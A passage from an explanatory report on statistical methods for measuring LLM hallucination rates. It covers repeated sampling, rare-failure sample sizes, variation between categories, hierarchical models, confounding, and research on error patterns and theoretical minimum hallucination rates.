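Miller works through a case between these extremes, in which the prompts' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. V_b is then 1/12 and V_w is 1/6. Two answers per prompt cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and even an unlimited number would cut it by only two thirds. Tripling the number of prompts, with one answer each, would also cut it by two thirds.

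Repeating prompts may narrow the interval less on real tests. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the typical model's interval by 14%, compared with 42% in Miller's example. The models ran at a low temperature setting, so repeats may be more useful at higher temperatures or for tasks other than programming.

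Repeats make most sense when new prompts are expensive, for instance because an expert has to write each reference answer. Zhou and colleagues give the most efficient number of answers per prompt as

K = √((V_w / V_b) × (cost of a new prompt / cost of another answer)).

If a new prompt costs eight times as much as another graded answer to an existing prompt, the best number of answers per prompt (K) is four in Miller's example, but only one or two with the typical variances that Zhou and colleagues measured. A pilot with two or three answers per prompt is enough to roughly estimate the variance within prompts (V_w) and between them (V_b). Repeated answers are more valuable when two models answer the same prompts, because much of the variation between prompts then cancels out, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found across many tests.

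Testers should average the answers to each prompt and then calculate the standard error from those averages. Zhou and colleagues show that treating a model's 495 runs as independent instead gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been for judging performance on new problems.

### Why lowering the temperature does not help

Setting the temperature to zero makes a model's answers nearly repeatable, but Miller advises against using it to reduce the variation within prompts. In his example with true-or-false questions, a model that gets a question wrong 60% of the time would get it wrong every time at temperature zero, and one that gets it wrong 40% of the time would always get it right. The variance within prompts, V_w, falls to zero, but the variance between prompts, V_b, rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the old total. An estimate from one answer per question is therefore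 no more precise than before, and repeating the questions can no longer improve it.

Setting the temperature to zero can also change the measured rate. If failure probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to two thirds, the average rate is 33%, but it drops to 25% at a temperature of zero. People using the product at its normal temperature would still see wrong answers 33% of the time, so testing at zero makes sense only if the product runs at that setting.

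### Rare failures

Some failures, such as an invented dose in a medical answer, matter even if they are very rare. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 3,000 independent prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs on average once per 1,000 prompts.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts designed to make models produce harmful content. A model that fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of passing all 520, and a model that fails on 1 in 2,000 would have a 77% chance. Passing every prompt therefore does little to distinguish the two models. The test would need about 4,600 prompts for the safer model to be ten times as likely as the other to pass them all.

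Finding a failure takes far fewer prompts than measuring its rate. One failure in 3,000 prompts gives an exact confidence interval of 0.0008% to 0.19%, or about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 540. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within half its value takes about 15,000 prompts, enough to produce around 15 failures.

Grading mistakes make this harder still. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a set of 3,000 answers would contain about three real failures, but a grader with a specificity of 0.99 would wrongly flag about 30 others. People would have to check every flagged answer.

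Prompts aimed at a suspected weakness can find rare failures much sooner than ordinary prompts. Kaur gives an example, with invented percentages, of a procedure that makes 90% of unsafe models fail but only 10% of safe ones. If the question is whether a model's failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, passing this procedure once is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure.

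### What division into topics costs

A sample large enough to estimate one overall rate may be far too small to estimate the rate for each topic. AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions. If a model answers 40% of them wrong, the standard error for the whole set is about 0.6 percentage points. But the questions cover 42 topics, or about 143 questions each, so the standard error for one topic is about 4 points, and its 95% interval extends about 8 points on either side of the estimate.

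The benchmark's published hallucination rate is less precise than that, because its denominator leaves out the questions a model answers correctly. If a model answers half the questions correctly, only about 71 per topic count towards its rate. At a hallucination rate of 40%, the standard error is then 5.8 percentage points. As models learn more facts, fewer questions will count and the margin of error will grow.

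Artificial Analysis runs each model through the set only once. Jackson and colleagues justify this by reporting that, for a sample of models, overall scores hardly changed across ten repetitions. Variation between repeated answers therefore adds little uncertainty to the overall score, but repeating the same questions doesn't measure how much a topic's rate would change with a different 143 questions.

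Jackson and colleagues have released 600 of the questions to the public, about 14 per topic. With that few questions, a measured rate of 40% has a standard error of about 13 points, so the true rate could easily be 20% or 60%. They warn that results from the public set are unreliable for individual topics and even for the six broad domains, which average 100 questions each.

A tester who wants to measure a 40% rate to within 5 points in each of the 42 topics needs about 369 questions per topic, or roughly 15,500 in total. At that margin, 6,000 questions are enough for 16 topics.

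## Measuring how failures spread across tasks

Even with many prompts in every category, measured hallucination rates will differ between categories by chance. A tester has to work out how much of the difference is real and whether it would extend to categories outside the test.

In this example, two invented systems each answered 200 independent prompts in each of ten categories. Each system hallucinated in 200 of its 2,000 answers, a rate of 10%. The table lists the number of failures in each category, from fewest to most.

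| System | Failures per 200 prompts, by category |
|---|---|
| A | 16, 18, 19, 20, 20, 20, 21, 21, 22, 23 |
| B | 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 50, 100 |

System B's two bad categories are requests for court rulings (50 failures) and for reading lists (100). The overall rate shows none of the difference between the systems.

### Do the differences exceed chance?

If a system's true rate were 10% everywhere, each category would have about 20 failures and 180 sound answers. The chi-square test adds up the squared gaps between the expected and observed counts, each divided by the expected count. A category with x failures contributes

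(x − 20)² / 20 + (x − 20)² / 180 = (x − 20)² / 18.

For System A, the squared gaps add up to 36, so chi-square is 2.0. For System B, they add up to 8,832, so chi-square is about 491.

Both chi-square values have nine degrees of freedom, because the total and any nine of the counts determine the tenth. If the true rate were the same in every category, chi-square would average 9 and exceed 16.9 in only 5% of tests. We therefore have no evidence that System A's rate differs between categories, but chance can't plausibly explain the differences in System B's results.

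A's counts are more even than chance usually produces. If the true rates were equal, chi-square would be 2.0 or less in under 1% of tests, so a tester who got this result from a real system should check for duplicated rows.

The test works with small samples too. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o fabricated 4 of 68 citations on major depressive disorder, 17 of 60 on binge eating disorder and 14 of 48 on body dysmorphic disorder. Chi-square was 13.7 on two degrees of freedom. If the true rates were equal, a value this large would occur about once in a thousand tests. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because citations in the same literature review are not independent. The test also assumes that the grader was equally accurate for all three conditions.

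### How far apart the true rates are

With enough prompts, a chi-square test will detect differences too small to matter. Suppose each of ten categories had 20,000 prompts, and their true rates typically differed from the 10% average by half a percentage point. The chi-square statistic would average about 59, far above the 5% significance threshold of 16.9, but few users would notice differences that small.

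A more useful measure is the standard deviation of the true rates between categories, which statisticians call τ (tau). Measured rates vary both because the true rates differ and because each sample contains different prompts. The two variances add up, so

τ² = variance of the measured rates − sampling variance.

With 200 prompts and a 10% rate, the sampling variance is 0.1 × 0.9 / 200, or 0.00045. System A's measured rates have a variance of 0.0001, less than chance alone would normally produce. Subtracting the sampling variance gives a negative number, so the estimate of τ is zero. For System B, the subtraction gives 0.02453 − 0.00045 = 0.02408, and the estimate of τ is the square root, about 15.5 percentage points.

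The true rates could still differ when the estimate is zero. If A's chi-square had been 9, the average when the true rates are equal, the estimate would also have been zero, but a τ of about 3 points would still have been compatible with the data. System B's estimate is also uncertain because it is based on only ten categories. The 95% interval for its τ is roughly 11 to 29 points, assuming the true rates follow a bell curve.

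Reviews of medical trials often report a related figure, I², the share of the observed variance that reflects real differences. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, warn that readers mistake I² for the size of those differences. I² is 98% for System B and would still be about 85% in the example with 20,000 prompts per category, even though the true rates there differ only about one-thirtieth as much.

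### Where the failures are concentrated

Two of System B's ten categories contain 150 of its 200 failures, or 75%. System A's worst two contain 45 of its 200, or 22.5%. If failures were spread exactly evenly, any two categories would contain 20%. But even if every category had the same true failure rate, the worst two would contain about 25% on average, because the tester picks them after seeing the results.

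A targeted fix could reduce the overall fabrication rate more when failures are concentrated in a few categories. System B's rate would be 3.1% without requests for court rulings and reading lists, while System A's would still be 9.7% without its two worst categories.

These shares apply to the test, which gave every category the same number of prompts. If court rulings and reading lists each made up 1% of real requests, and the other eight categories shared the rest equally, those two categories would account for about a fifth of the failures System B's users encountered.

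### Why the worst category usually looks worse than it is

A category can have the most failures because the system handles it badly, because the sample happened to contain difficult prompts, or both. System A's worst category had 23 failures, but our best guess for a new set of 200 prompts from the same category is about 20.

The problem is worse in small categories. Suppose the tester divided System A's prompts into 100 narrow categories of 20, each with a true failure rate of 10%. About 12 categories would have no failures, and there is about a two-in-three chance that the worst category would have at least six, a rate of 30% or more. Reporting that category as the system's main weakness would be a mistake, because its higher rate would be due to chance.

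Partial pooling reduces this problem by moving each category's rate towards the average. The less information a category contains, the further its rate moves:

adjusted rate = average + w × (category's rate − average),

w = τ² / (τ² + sampling variance).

For System A, τ is zero, so w is zero and every category's adjusted rate is 10%. For System B, w is 0.98, and the rate for reading lists falls only from 50% to 49%. If the tester gave System B an eleventh category with just five prompts, and it failed two of them, the category's raw rate would be 40%. With a w of about 0.57, the adjusted rate would be 27%.

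A hierarchical model estimates the average rate, the spread between categories and each category's rate together. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for doing this. Its model assumes that the categories' log-odds follow a bell curve and estimates the curve's centre and width from the results. The log-odds of a rate p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), so 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes −2.2.

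They applied the partial-pooling model to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and estimated accuracy at 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. Averaging over all the questions would give about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The model instead weights the two subjects equally, which gives an overall accuracy of about 66%. Equal weighting is right only for someone who cares equally about both. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) also uses partial pooling, but it weights the estimates for narrower subjects by expected use.

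Such models need starting assumptions, called priors, which matter most when data are scarce. The prior in Luettgau and colleagues' example sets the typical difference between categories at around 0.1 on the log-odds scale, but System B's categories have a standard deviation of about 1.2 on that scale. With only a handful of prompts in each category, a tester who copied this prior would get estimates for court rulings and reading lists that are much too close to those for the other categories.

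*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that hierarchical models are standard in the natural and social sciences but still largely absent from AI evaluation. It compared them with three simpler methods and found that the ones that ignored how the data were grouped gave biased estimates. The paper also promotes the HiBayES software, so an independent comparison would be useful.

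### Categories nobody tested

A tester may want to draw conclusions about more than the ten categories in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second are less certain. The same distinction applies between the tested categories and the wider population of similar categories.

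If System B will only ever face these ten categories, equally often, its overall rate is 10% with a margin of about 1.1 points. If the tester drew the ten at random from a much longer list, the margin for the average over the whole list is

t × √((τ² + sampling variance) / K),

where K is the number of categories. The multiplier t replaces the usual 1.96 because a few categories give only a rough estimate of the spread. It is 2.26 for ten categories, so System B's margin is about 11 points, ten times as wide.

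Adding prompts to each category reduces only the sampling variance, which is already tiny. With System B's spread and six categories, the margin is t × 15.5 / √6, where t is 2.57, or about 16 points, however many prompts each category contains. With 42 categories, it would be about 5 points.

That margin concerns the average. A user with a new kind of task needs a prediction interval, the range in which the true rate for one new category will probably fall. Siemens and colleagues calculate it as

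average ± t × √(τ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the average.

The method comes from meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies. In one example, 22 studies tested exercise programmes for people with heart failure. Quality of life improved by 7.4 points on average on a 105-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 10.3. The prediction interval ran from an improvement of 20 points to a worsening of 5. The programmes are estimated to clearly help, by at least five points, in about 65% of comparable studies and to do clear harm in about 3%.

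The gap can be just as large for language models. *Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions* combined 39 studies and found that models answered 63.7% of questions correctly, with a confidence interval of 60.3% to 67.1%. The prediction interval was 29.7% to 91.7%, so a score of 40% in the next study would be within the expected range, even though it is far below the confidence interval.

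Calculating the interval in log-odds, which can take any value, and converting its ends back to percentages avoids impossible negative rates. Applying the formula directly to System B's percentages gives −27% to 47%. System B's average log-odds is −2.88, with a τ of 1.22 and a standard error of 0.40. Its interval runs from −5.79 to 0.03 in log-odds, or from 0.3% to 51%. System A's runs from 8.6% to 11.6%.

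*Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, a medical review, used the log-odds scale because most of its proportions were below 20% or above 80%. It also did not combine results whose prediction interval was wider than 10%. A tester who followed that rule would publish System B's ten rates without an average.

A 95% prediction interval covers 95% of true effects on average over many repetitions, so a particular interval may cover more or less (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*). *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* points out that the formula also assumes a bell-curve distribution.

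That assumption fails badly for System B. Siemens and colleagues' method for estimating the share of cases beyond a threshold implies that 52% of new categories would have rates above 5%, but only two of the ten tested categories did. Eight of System B's rates are close to 3% and two are far higher, so a single bell curve fits poorly. Counting categories directly is safer here. Two out of ten gives an exact 95% interval of 2.5% to 56% for the share of categories above 5%.

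### When several models take the same test

Testing several models on the same categories also shows whether they fail in the same ones. Generalizability theory, which comes from educational measurement, divides the variation in scores into differences between models, differences between categories, and interactions, which arise when one model is relatively weak in a category that another handles well. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) applies the theory's two stages to an audit of chatbots' brand recommendations. The first stage estimates the variation from each source, and the second projects how reliable the results would be with more repeated answers or more models.

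The usual summary is the generalizability coefficient, the proportion of the variation in models' average scores that reflects stable differences between the models. If it is near 1, the models would probably rank in a similar order on a different set of categories. *AI Cartography* (2026) applies generalizability theory to six benchmarks and divides the interaction variance by the number of benchmarks, so adding benchmarks makes a ranking more reliable.

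*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the theory to five models' results on four safety benchmarks, each run with four scaffolds (the software around a model). It excluded a sixth model that lacked a result on one benchmark. The coefficient was only 0.25. Interactions between model and benchmark made up about 59% of the random variation, so which model looked safest depended heavily on the benchmark. The study projected that the coefficient would rise to 0.51 with twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds. These figures are rough because the study included only five models, and the 95% interval for the coefficient ran from 0 to 0.88.

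This analysis needs repeated measurements. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) notes that a single run can't separate the highest-order interaction from random noise. Readers therefore can't calculate the true spread from a published table that gives only one percentage per model and category and no sample sizes.

### Categories chosen by hand

All the calculations for untested categories assume that testers picked the tested categories at random, but most testers choose them deliberately. Naser selected four academic fields to cover a range of literature sizes and publication cultures. The failure rates he measured for requested references ran from 27% to 50%. If we treated the fields as a random sample, the prediction interval for a fifth field would be about 12% to 74%. But choosing such different fields may have increased the spread, and he did not draw them from a defined list.

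*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) is an extreme case. It tested four small models on 50 questions in each of three domains and found that hallucination rates differed across domains by a factor of 37. With only three domains, replacing one could change that factor greatly.

Adding more prompts won't remove the error that comes from hand-picking categories, because researchers set the categories rather than sample them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates the parts of a test that researchers sample, such as questions, from those they set, such as the scoring method. A larger sample reduces only the error from the sampled parts. For the parts researchers set, the paper recommends trying several designs, or at least reporting how much the result depends on the choice.

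A simple check is to leave out one category at a time. System A's overall rate stays between 9.8% and 10.2% whichever category the tester omits. Omitting the reading-list category lowers System B's overall rate from 10% to 5.6% and its τ from 15.5 points to about 7. If one category has that much influence, the report should limit its conclusion to the named categories. A better approach is to list every category users might need, perhaps 60 of them, and test 20 chosen at random.

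### A decision rule for "systemic"

A tester needs to write down a rule for applying the definition of "systemic" (a material failure rate in most categories) before seeing any results. One workable rule has four parts.

1. Set the material rate. Here it is 5% of responses.
2. Set the share of categories that must exceed it. Here it is more than half, so at least six out of ten.
3. Test whether each category's true rate is above 5%, and separately whether it is below 5%, with a correction for the number of categories.
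4. Call the failures systemic if at least six categories are demonstrably above 5%, and not systemic if at least five are demonstrably below it. Otherwise, the verdict is "undecided".

The correction matters because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If ten categories all had true rates of exactly 5% and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of studies would wrongly find at least one category above the threshold. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed 5% chance of a false alarm by the number of categories, leaving 0.5% for each of the ten tests.

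With 200 prompts per category, a category then needs at least 20 failures to count as above 5%. Seven of System A's categories have that many, so its failures are systemic. (Holm's method, a less strict correction that gives the same protection, passes all ten.)

The verdict for System B is "undecided". Its failure rates for court rulings and reading lists are clearly above 5%. The other eight categories have measured rates of 2% to 4.5%, but a category must have two or fewer failures to count as below 5%, and all eight have more.

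This caution is justified because the sample is small for this purpose. Luettgau and colleagues make a similar point about safety thresholds. If the limit is 25%, it makes little sense to treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as dangerous without considering the uncertainty in both scores.

The tester could collect more prompts. A category with a true rate of 3% needs roughly 1,250 prompts for an 80% chance of showing that its rate is below 5%. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes how to save effort by ending tests whose results are already clear and concentrating on the uncertain ones. The tester would stop testing court rulings and reading lists and spend the remaining budget on the other eight categories. But anyone using ordinary significance tests should decide beforehand when to check the results, because checking after every batch and stopping at the first favourable result produces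 more false positives.

A hierarchical model can also settle System B's case, because it analyzes the eight low categories together. With the log-odds average and τ estimated earlier, each category has a 4% to 38% chance of a true rate above 5%. About one of the eight probably exceeds that rate. System B's failures would be systemic only if at least four did, and the probability of that is about 2%. If the tester's rule had specified this model and a cut-off of 5%, the verdict would be "not systemic". Switching to the model only after the first method was inconclusive would defeat the purpose of having a rule.

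Luettgau and colleagues argue that hierarchical models need no separate correction for multiple tests, because they estimate everything at once. That is reasonable if the model fits, since partial pooling already moves results that are extreme by chance towards the average. Their rule for declaring two results equivalent is less convincing, because it requires only that one interval lie entirely inside the other. A category with ten prompts has an interval so wide that it could contain almost any other.

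A different correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive findings. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied it to a stated list of main tests and labelled the rest exploratory. This is good practice for hallucination studies too, because testers often notice patterns they had not planned to test.

These verdicts cover only the ten categories tested. If the tester drew those categories at random from a longer list, System A's ten out of ten above 5% gives an exact interval of 69% to 100% for the share of the list above that rate, so its verdict extends to the list. System B's two out of ten gives an interval of 2.5% to 56%, which includes values above half, so this count leaves its verdict for the list undecided.

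### How merging and splitting change the verdict

The rule's result still depends on how the tester divides the answers into categories. The next table applies the rule to the same 2,000 answers from System B, divided in four ways.

| Division of System B's prompts | Categories above 5% | Categories below 5% | Verdict | Share of prompts in categories above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten categories | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Undecided | 20% |
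| Court rulings and reading lists each split into five subjects | 10 of 18 | 0 of 18 | Systemic | 20% |
| Two broad groups, each with one bad category and four others | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | Systemic | 100% |
| Court rulings and reading lists combined, the other eight in two groups of four | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Not systemic | 20% |

The second row assumes that failures occur at the same rate in all five subjects. In the third row, the group with reading lists has 120 failures in 1,000 prompts and the group with court rulings has 80, so the one bad category in each group makes the four sound categories grouped with it look bad. In the last row, each group of four has 25 failures in 800 prompts, which is enough to show that its average rate is below 5%.

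Splitting the prompts into many small categories can also hide a systemic problem. If the tester divided System A's prompts into 100 categories of 20, a category would need at least six failures to count as above 5% after the correction. Only about one category would have that many, so the verdict would change from "systemic" to "undecided".

The share of prompts in the last column is harder to manipulate. It stays at 20% when the tester splits the bad categories, because the new categories contain the same prompts. It can still rise to 100% if the tester merges good categories with bad ones. A report should give the number of prompts and failures in the narrowest categories available, so readers can regroup them and see whether the conclusion changes.

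## Finding the patterns and causes behind uneven failure rates

A test can clearly show that a model hallucinates more often on legal prompts than on medical ones even if the subject isn't the cause. The legal prompts may include more requests of a kind the model handles badly in every subject.

### Separating the subject from the request

Suppose that in both law and medicine, a model hallucinates in 30% of its answers to requests for citations and in 3% of its other answers. Suppose also that these requests make up 60% of the legal prompts but only 10% of the medical ones.

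| Subject | Rate when asked for citations | Rate on other prompts | Share of prompts asking for citations | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 30% | 3% | 60% | 19.2% |
| Medicine | 30% | 3% | 10% | 5.7% |

The overall rate for law is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 3% = 19.2%, more than three times the rate for medicine. The subject appears to matter only because it is correlated with another factor that affects the rate, a problem statisticians call confounding. A test of spread would correctly find that the two rates differ, but training the model on more case law would not address the cause.

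Confounding can also hide a difference in the opposite direction. If the model were slightly better at law than at medicine, with failure rates of 25% and 2% on the two kinds of prompt, its overall failure rate in law would be 15.8%. That would still be nearly three times its rate in medicine, even though the model did better in law on both kinds of prompt.

The simplest remedy is to test every combination of subject and request, with perhaps 200 prompts in each. The tester can then compare law with medicine separately for each kind of request. If the prompts have already been collected, the tester can instead weight the averages so that both subjects have the same mix of requests. If citation requests made up 35% of each, both subjects in the table would have a failure rate of 12.45%.

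Crossing becomes expensive when there are many features, since ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations. A regression can estimate their separate effects from fewer prompts. For two features, a logistic regression has the form

log-odds of a hallucination = a + b × law + c × citation + d × law × citation,

where "law" and "citation" are 1 if the prompt has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, b and d are zero and c is 2.63, so asking for citations multiplies the odds of a hallucination by about 14 in either subject. If the tester left out the citation terms, the regression would report that a legal subject multiplies the odds by 3.9.

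The last coefficient, d, shows whether citation requests raise the odds more in one subject than in the other. Measuring such a difference as precisely as the average gap between the subjects takes four times as many prompts. With 200 prompts per combination and the rates in the table, the average gap has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, while the difference between how much citation requests raise the rate in law and in medicine has a standard error of 4.9 points.

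If every legal prompt asks for citations and no medical prompt does, regression can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of asking for citations. It also can't adjust for a feature that nobody recorded. The regression should include only features of the prompt, not of the answer. Requests for citations may lead to longer answers with more claims to get wrong, so adjusting for answer length would remove part of the effect that the tester wants to measure.

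### Confirming a pattern on new prompts

Testers often find suspicious features by reading the failures. Testing many features risks false alarms, just as testing many categories does. If testers check 40 independent features that make no difference, each at the 5% level, they have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm.

It's better to split the prompts at random before looking at any answers. The tester can then search one half freely for patterns, write down any they find as a rule that somebody else could apply, and check the rule on the other half. Related prompts, such as several questions based on the same web page, should stay in the same half, because otherwise the second half partly repeats the first.

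A real pattern will usually look weaker when it is tested on new prompts. Suppose 12 of 30 prompts about events before 1900 fail in the first half of the data (40%), and the tester picks this feature because it has the highest failure rate. The tester then writes 100 new prompts of the same kind, and 22 fail, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 14% to 31%. If prompts about later events fail 8% of the time, the pattern holds, but the report should give the failure rate as 22%.

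### References on three mental-health topics

*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, published in November 2025, avoided the main confounding problem by keeping the task the same. GPT-4o wrote one general and one specialised literature review for each of three disorders. It invented 6% of its references on depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. Every prompt called for references, so the difference can't be because some topics had a larger share of citation requests.

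The study concludes that citations were more accurate for widely studied, publicly recognised disorders. However, it covered only three disorders, and they differ in other ways besides how well known they are. The kind of review may matter too. GPT-4o invented 16.7% of the references in the general review on binge eating disorder, so its rate in the specialised review must have been above the 28% average for the two reviews.

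The larger problem is that the researchers analysed only one output per prompt, as PsyPost reports. Each disorder's rate depends on just two texts, and a second run might have produced different rates. The 176 references came to about 29 per review. If the intraclass correlation within reviews was only 0.05, the design effect would be 2.4. Dividing the chi-square value of 13.7 by 2.4 gives 5.7, just below the 5% significance threshold of 6.0. The apparent one-in-a-thousand result could therefore be compatible with equal rates. More reviews per prompt would have given a better test of whether the rates differ.

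*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, spread its checking more widely. Each model wrote one short paper on each of 42 topics, and the 84 papers contained 636 citations, an average of fewer than eight each. With the same intraclass correlation, the design effect would be about 1.3.

The mental-health study's breakdown, reported in Mallett (2025), contradicts the article's headline, *Study: ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time*. GPT-4o invented 35 of the 176 references, or 20%. Another 64 were real but contained mistakes such as a wrong date or page number, and 77 were correct.

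The invented references shared a recognisable form. More than 94% came with a DOI, the code publishers use to identify an article, and 64% of those codes led to a real paper on an unrelated topic. A checker that only tested whether the code worked would have passed about 60% of the invented references.

### Errors that repeat

A more direct way to find patterns is to look for short rules that each pick out many errors. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) introduces PALLA, a method that automates this search.

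1. The model produces a batch of outputs, between 50 and 500 depending on the task.
2. An automatic checker marks each one as valid or invalid and, where possible, gives the reason. For computer code, the checker is a compiler, the program that translates code into a form a machine can run.
3. PALLA sorts the invalid outputs by reason.
4. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, compares each group with valid outputs and writes filters, which are small programs that read the beginning of an output and look for a particular error.
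5. PALLA keeps the filters that catch errors without rejecting many valid outputs.

The researchers then blocked outputs that matched the filters, collected the remaining errors and repeated the process, for three rounds in total. They tested five open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four tasks. The tasks were writing code in MLIR, a language used for building compilers; writing code in TypeScript, which is common in web development; designing drug-like molecules; and summarising conversations without revealing private details.

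The next table gives the range across the five models. The last column compares how often filters caught errors from other models with how often they caught errors from the model they were made for.

| Task | Errors caught by all filters | Errors caught by the three most active filters | Catch rate on other models ÷ catch rate on own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLIR code | 49% to 85% | 22% to 52% | 0.35 |
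| Molecules | 45% to 74% | 17% to 62% | 0.24 |
| Summaries | 56% to 95% | 32% to 76% | 0.82 |
| TypeScript code | 4% to 99% | 0% to 75% | 0.95 |

In most cases, a few rules account for a large share of the errors. PALLA learned 20 MLIR filters for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and three of them caught 70% of the errors that the whole set could catch. If each filter had caught an equal share with no overlap, three would have caught 15%.

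Most of these are validity errors, not false facts. A program that changes a value it declared constant is invalid but contains no false claim about the world, and a summary that reveals somebody's name may be accurate. However, one of the clearest patterns is fabrication. A single filter for three nonexistent MLIR operations, including "torch.aten.softmax", matched 35% of the errors from the same Qwen model. An invented function can evidently recur across many outputs, which makes it easier to detect than a different invented book each time.

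Removing one failure pattern can expose another. For the smallest Qwen model, 260 of 500 TypeScript programs failed with the same syntax error. After the first round of filters, only seven did so, but failures of another type rose from 23 to 51. A tester who blocks the most common error should therefore measure the overall failure rate again instead of subtracting that error's share from it.

The catch rates may be somewhat too high, because it is not clear whether Kim and colleagues calculated them on outputs that they had not used to create the filters. They did use new prompts to measure the final improvement for summaries and TypeScript. PALLA also needs many errors to learn from, so finding patterns in a model that rarely fails takes a much larger sample. Google's Gemma 3, for example, wrote valid TypeScript 95% of the time, which left only 25 failures, and the resulting filters caught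 4% of its errors.

### Whether different models make the same errors

The last column of the table suggests that how much models share the same errors depends on the task. Every model tended to reveal names in summaries, usually in phrases such as "approved by John", so filters made for one model worked well on the others. The errors in MLIR code and molecules were much more specific to each model, but filters made for Gemma still caught 43% of the invalid molecules from the largest Qwen model.

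The 0.95 for TypeScript is misleading, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. One filter rejects any output that begins with blank space, because the smallest Qwen model almost always follows a blank start with an empty program. But Gemma often starts valid programs with a blank line, so the filter rejects most of its output, valid or not. Researchers comparing models should also report how many valid outputs each filter rejects from the other models.

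Two models can state false facts in response to the same questions without giving the same wrong answers. Suppose each model fails on 20% of 1,000 questions. If their failures were independent, they would both fail on about 40. If they both fail on 120, the overlap could just mean that some questions are harder than others. But if they also give the same wrong answer to 90 of those 120, they probably learned the same misconception or learned from the same faulty source.

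Kalai and colleagues give examples of both situations, though only a few. Several models miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because they receive the word as fragments such as "EEP" instead of single letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model, which spells the word out before answering, got it right. By contrast, when they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. Two random wrong guesses at a birthday have a 1 in 364 chance of matching, so two models that agreed on a wrong date would be strong evidence of a common source.

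This affects how well one model can check another. Comparing their answers should expose most invented birthdays, because the inventions will rarely match, but it will miss a misconception that both models learned.

### Facts that appear only once

Different errors can have the same cause. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives a mathematical argument for one such cause in base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained to be useful assistants.

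The argument applies to arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. The fact that 572 is smaller than 120,523 is not arbitrary, because it follows from the rules of arithmetic. Suppose the training text contains n arbitrary facts, counting repetitions.

1. Some facts in any new text will not have appeared in the training text. To estimate how many, remove one of the n facts at random. The chance that it appears nowhere else is the share of facts that appear exactly once. The next new fact is in almost the same position as the one removed, so this share also estimates the chance that the next fact will be new. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.
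2. A calibrated model gives statements probabilities that match how often they occur in real text. If 20% of the facts in real text are new to it, it must give new statements a total probability of about 20%.
3. The model can't tell which new statements are true, and there are far more false ones. Nearly all the new statements it generates will therefore be false.

The minimum hallucination rate for that kind of fact is therefore close to the share of facts seen once. More precisely, with at least 99% probability,

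hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n.

A perfectly calibrated model that had seen a million facts, 20% of them only once, would have a fabrication rate of at least 19.3% if there were a billion false statements for every true one. The third term can make the formula useless when there are few ways to be wrong. Each birthday has only 364 wrong dates, so that term alone subtracts 82 percentage points from the minimum rate.

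Kalai and colleagues solved this problem in 2025 and extended the argument to questions that the model can decline. If there are E wrong answers to each question and N training examples, their bound is

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration.

If a perfectly calibrated model is trained on 100 million examples of birthdays, and 20% of them appear only once, its minimum fabrication rate is 18%. With only a million examples, the allowance for chance is larger, so the guaranteed minimum drops below 8%.

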